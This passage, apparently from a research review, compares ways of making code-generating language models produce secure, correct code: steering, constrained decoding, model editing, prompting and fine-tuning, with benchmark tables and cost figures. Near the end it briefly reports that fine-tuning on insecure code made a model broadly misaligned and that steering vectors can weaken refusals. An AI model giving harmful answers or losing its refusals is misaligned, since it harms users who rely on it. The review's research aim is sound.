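| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 / 49.7 | Constrained decoding | 72.8 / 59.2 | 78.8 / 52.9 | 85.9 / 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3 / 52.8 | Constrained decoding | 79.4 / 62.4 | 84.4 / 60.3 | 80.1 / 63.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 68.1 / 42.1 | SafeCoder | 35.0 / 25.5 | 65.7 / 48.2 | 36.7 / 28.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.2 / 44.2 | SafeCoder | 65.6 / 49.0 | 76.5 / 48.7 | 66.3 / 50.0 |
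| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 / 49.7 | Security comment | 66.6 / 46.2 | 78.8 / 52.9 | 71.8 / 49.2 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 73.0 / 45.5 | Security comment | 19.6 / 13.7 | 72.9 / 46.4 | 23.4 / 15.6 |

Constrained decoding had a higher joint rate than steering, by 6.3 points in Llama and 2.0 points in DeepSeek-Coder. This advantage may be partly specific to CodeGuard+, because Fu and colleagues developed the benchmark and the decoding method together. On CWEval, steering was ahead by 0.9 points in both models, which is about the size of the uncertainty in each figure. The study's claim that its approach outperforms every baseline holds only if the combination of steering and constrained decoding counts as its own.

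SafeCoder halved CodeLlama's pass@1 and cut its joint rate by 17 points. Part of this loss may come from SafeCoder training models to answer instructions, while the benchmark tests them on continuing unfinished code. In Mistral, SafeCoder and steering had almost the same joint rate. On CWEval, SafeCoder had a lower joint rate than the untreated model, with 4.6% against 19.0% in CodeLlama and 12.1% against 17.0% in Mistral.

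The security comment gave StarCoder2 a security ratio of 81.7%, the highest of any method on that model, but cut its joint rate from 45.5% to 13.7%. Wendlinger and colleagues read the outputs of models given this comment and found that many contained only more comments. StarCoder2 is trained to continue text, and more comments are a natural continuation of a comment.

The comment looks better if a developer can generate several programs and pick one. On CWEval, the chance that at least one of ten programs from CodeLlama was both secure and correct rose from 38.9% to 51.0% with the comment and to 41.7% with steering. Mistral showed the same pattern, but Llama and DeepSeek-Coder did slightly better with steering. A coding agent could pick from several programs by running tests and a security scanner on each one.

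### CoSec against model editing

In Sun and colleagues' study, CoSec improved the security ratio less than DINM and UltraEdit did, and it did poorly when they reworded the SQL injection task. At the lowest temperature, the untreated models wrote secure code for about 95% of the variants, and CoSec lowered this to 80%. SafeEdit raised the joint rate on CodeGuard+ in all eight models, but CoSec lowered it in seven of them and reduced the average from 44.3% to 36.6%.

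These comparisons may be somewhat unfair to CoSec. At a temperature of 0.1, a model's answers are nearly identical, so five attempts should solve few more exercises than one. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without CoSec behaved this way on HumanEval, with a pass@1 of 82.7% and a pass@5 of 86.3%. With CoSec, the same model scored 75.3% and 94.6%, almost exactly its scores at a temperature of 0.8. CoSec seems to have sampled similarly at every temperature setting. If so, part of its loss on the reworded prompts comes from more varied sampling and has little to do with the helper model's knowledge of security.

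Sun and colleagues also compared SafeEdit with LoRA fine-tuning on two Llama models, using the harmonic mean of the security ratio and HumanEval pass@1. At the lowest temperature, SafeEdit scored 55.4 against LoRA's 52.9 on Llama-3.1-8B, but 43.4 against 45.4 on Llama-3.2-3B. On the smaller model, SafeEdit was ahead at the two higher temperatures. It produced more correct code than LoRA in C++, JavaScript and TypeScript on both models. Since SafeEdit is itself mostly a fine-tuning method, this is closer to a comparison of two kinds of fine-tuning than a test of editing against fine-tuning.

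### Fine-tuning and prompting in larger models

The comparisons above with steering and model editing use open models of 3 to 16 billion parameters. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning and prompting on GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Each model completed ten risky programs in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, ten times each. CodeQL and a script for Go scanned the code for flaws, and one of the researchers checked the results by hand.

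They tried three ways of prompting:

- Negative examples: the prompt contains the model's own insecure program and tells the model not to write code like it.
- Security instructions: the prompt lists practices such as validating input and preventing cross-site scripting. The study calls this chain-of-thought prompting.
- Meta prompting: the model first writes its own prompt for secure coding, and the researchers add that to the task.

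For fine-tuning, they used LoRA and secure programs that CodeQL had cleared. Each flaw has a severity score from 0 to 10, and the study measures improvement as

improvement = (total severity before − total severity after) / total severity before

Averaged over the four models that the researchers could fine-tune, negative examples reduced total severity by 22%, security instructions by 43%, meta prompting by 59% and fine-tuning by 80%. The 80% is relative to the untreated output, although the study's introduction gives the baseline as meta prompting. Fine-tuning left about half as much severity as meta prompting.

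Even this difference may be largely an artefact of the training data. The fine-tuned models were trained on secure completions of the same ten tasks used for testing, so they had already seen correct answers. The researchers also ran no functional tests, so a program with less code could score as an improvement. The severity score also improves when a repair replaces one flaw with a less severe one. If a repair removes a command injection (9.8) but adds an error message that reveals internal details (5.4), the total falls by 45%.

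Some repairs introduced new flaws, especially improper input validation (CWE-20), often in the code that the model had added to check its input. Including insecure programs in the prompt as negative examples sometimes increased the number of flaws in Java and JavaScript, perhaps because the model imitated those programs. All the methods handled SQL injection well, but missing limits on request rates (CWE-770) were much harder to fix.

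In these results, prompting looks more promising for large models than Yan and Yao's hints did for Llama, but without functional tests, the two can't be compared properly. Prompting also had a much smaller effect in the repository tasks that SecurityBrief reported on.

### What each method costs

The table compares the resources each method needs for a model of about eight billion parameters. Sun and colleagues measured the times for UltraEdit, SafeEdit and CoSec on Llama-3.1-8B with one GPU. Yan and Yao used four GPUs to fine-tune the same model.

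| Method | Material | Preparation | Extra work during generation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCS-Code | 50 pairs | Recording activations, search for the best layer | One vector addition per token | Activations |
| DuoSteer | Hundreds of pairs per class, sampled from the model | Testing heads, search for strengths | Vector additions at selected heads | Activations |
| UltraEdit | 710 pairs | 95 seconds | None | Weights |
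| SafeEdit | 710 pairs and general exercises | About 7 hours | None | Weights |
| Yan and Yao's fine-tuning | 5,000 programs | 18 minutes | None | Weights |
| CoSec | 710 pairs | About 1.7 hours | A second model | Token probabilities |
| Constrained decoding | Hand-written constraints | Developers' time | A check at each token | Token probabilities |
| Hints | A list of pitfalls | None | A longer prompt | None |

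Sun and colleagues report that UltraEdit takes 50 to 100 seconds, and their measurements for six models range from 57 to 103 seconds. These times exclude the hours SafeEdit then needs to restore correctness.

CoSec is slow because the helper has to run for every token. Sun and colleagues say in the introduction that it makes generation two to three times slower, but their measurements range from 1.4 times for CodeGen-6B, which had a very small helper, to 3.2 times for Llama-3.1-8B, whose helper was another copy of the same eight-billion-parameter model. They measured seconds per HumanEval exercise, so the figures also depend on the length of the answers. Llama's time fell from 0.52 to 0.44 seconds with UltraEdit, even though editing a model doesn't change the amount of computation per token. A difference that small is therefore not meaningful, but the increase to 1.68 seconds with CoSec clearly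 is.

Fine-tuning models of this size takes little compute, although researchers who favour steering often cite its expense. Yan and Yao's fine-tuning run took little more than one GPU-hour, and their own method may well have taken more. If they tried every combination in their grid of at least 100 settings per class, they generated at least 27,400 answers to the 274 questions, and CodeQL and GPT-4.1 had to judge each one. They also had to sample the pairs and test 256 heads per class. SCS-Code takes much less compute to prepare, and its single vector addition adds almost nothing to generation time. The main expense of fine-tuning is more likely to be collecting good secure and insecure examples, which steering also needs, though in smaller numbers.

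The methods differ more sharply in the access they require. Steering requires the activations at every token, which closed services do not currently expose, and model editing requires the weights. Fine-tuning sometimes requires neither, because some providers train a private copy of a closed model on a customer's examples. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash this way, but OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5 at the time. Sun and colleagues recommend CoSec when the weights are unavailable, but it still needs the probabilities of the possible next tokens and a way to change the choice at each step, which a service may not allow. Prompting requires none of this access, so it works with any model.

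### What training can add and what it can disturb

The main argument for training is that it can teach a model something new. Suppose a library introduces a safe replacement for a dangerous function after a model's training data ends. The model has no representation of the new function, so no repair direction could make it write the function's name reliably, but a few hundred training examples could teach it to. Like training, a hint in the prompt can supply this knowledge, by naming the function and explaining its arguments.

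Training can also change behaviour that it was not meant to affect. *Bridging Generation and Training* reviews a study in which fine-tuning made two open models invent fewer package names but also lowered their HumanEval scores. Yan and Yao cite *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it broadly misaligned and lead it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

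That finding does not carry over directly to security training, which pushes a model in the opposite direction. It is more relevant to SecVecCoder, which deliberately trains one copy of the model on vulnerable programs and then subtracts what that copy learned. The subtraction should move the repaired model away from any bad habits the copy picked up, but confirming this would require testing the repaired model's answers to unrelated questions. Yan and Yao use the finding to explain why their own fine-tuned model did badly, but they tested only programming tasks from the five classes, so they offer no direct evidence for that explanation.

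Steering can have similar side effects. Researchers have found that adding a vector for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. But a developer can remove the vector, or use gating to limit it to risky code, whereas a change to the weights affects every conversation. Tests of general ability, such as those for GoodVibe, might not reveal either problem, because a model can refuse less often and still keep its score on a coding or knowledge benchmark.

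### Combining methods

A developer could use several of these methods at once because they act at different points. Hints in the prompt change the text the model reads, steering changes its activations, and constrained decoding changes which tokens it chooses. Hints shift the activations almost perpendicular to Yan and Yao's repair direction, which they take as a sign that hints and steering complement each other.

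The results offer only modest support for combining DuoSteer with hints. Adding DuoSteer to hints raised the product of correctness and the non-vulnerable share in three classes. The largest gain was in unsafe deserialisation, from 13.8% to 52.6%, but DuoSteer without hints reached 94.1% there. The combination beat DuoSteer alone only for path traversal (47.4% against 43.0%) and code injection (18.9% against 17.2%). For path traversal, the untreated model still did slightly better than the combination, at 48.9%, and the gain for code injection amounts to about one program. Yan and Yao kept the steering strengths they had chosen for prompts without hints, so retuning them might improve the results.

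On CodeGuard+, combining steering with constrained decoding raised the joint rate above that of constrained decoding alone by 2.4 points in Llama and 1.2 points in DeepSeek-Coder, as the earlier table shows. In Llama, the combination's pass@1 was 85.9%, 7 points above steering alone and 13 above constrained decoding alone, possibly because steering makes the model more likely to write the required phrases without being forced to, so the constraints change its output less. On CWEval, the combination scored 0.6 points higher than steering alone in Llama and 0.4 points lower in DeepSeek-Coder.

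Adding steering did not make up for the harm when the other method had already made a model worse. In CodeLlama, it raised SafeCoder's joint rate from 25.5% to 28.3%, but steering alone reached 48.2%. Similarly, in StarCoder2, steering combined with the security comment reached 15.6%, compared with 46.4% for steering alone.

Sun and colleagues combined SafeEdit with CoSec in two Llama models at three temperatures. The combination had the best security ratio in three of the six settings and the best pass@1 in five. The largest gain in security was in Llama-3.2-3B at a temperature of 0.8, where the ratio was 63.6% with CoSec, 72.1% with SafeEdit and 79.4% with both. In Llama-3.1-8B, CoSec alone had a higher security ratio than the combination at the two lower temperatures, by 2.2 and 5.5 points, but it produced far fewer correct programs. The combination also loses one of the main advantages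 of changing the weights, because the helper model has to run for every token.
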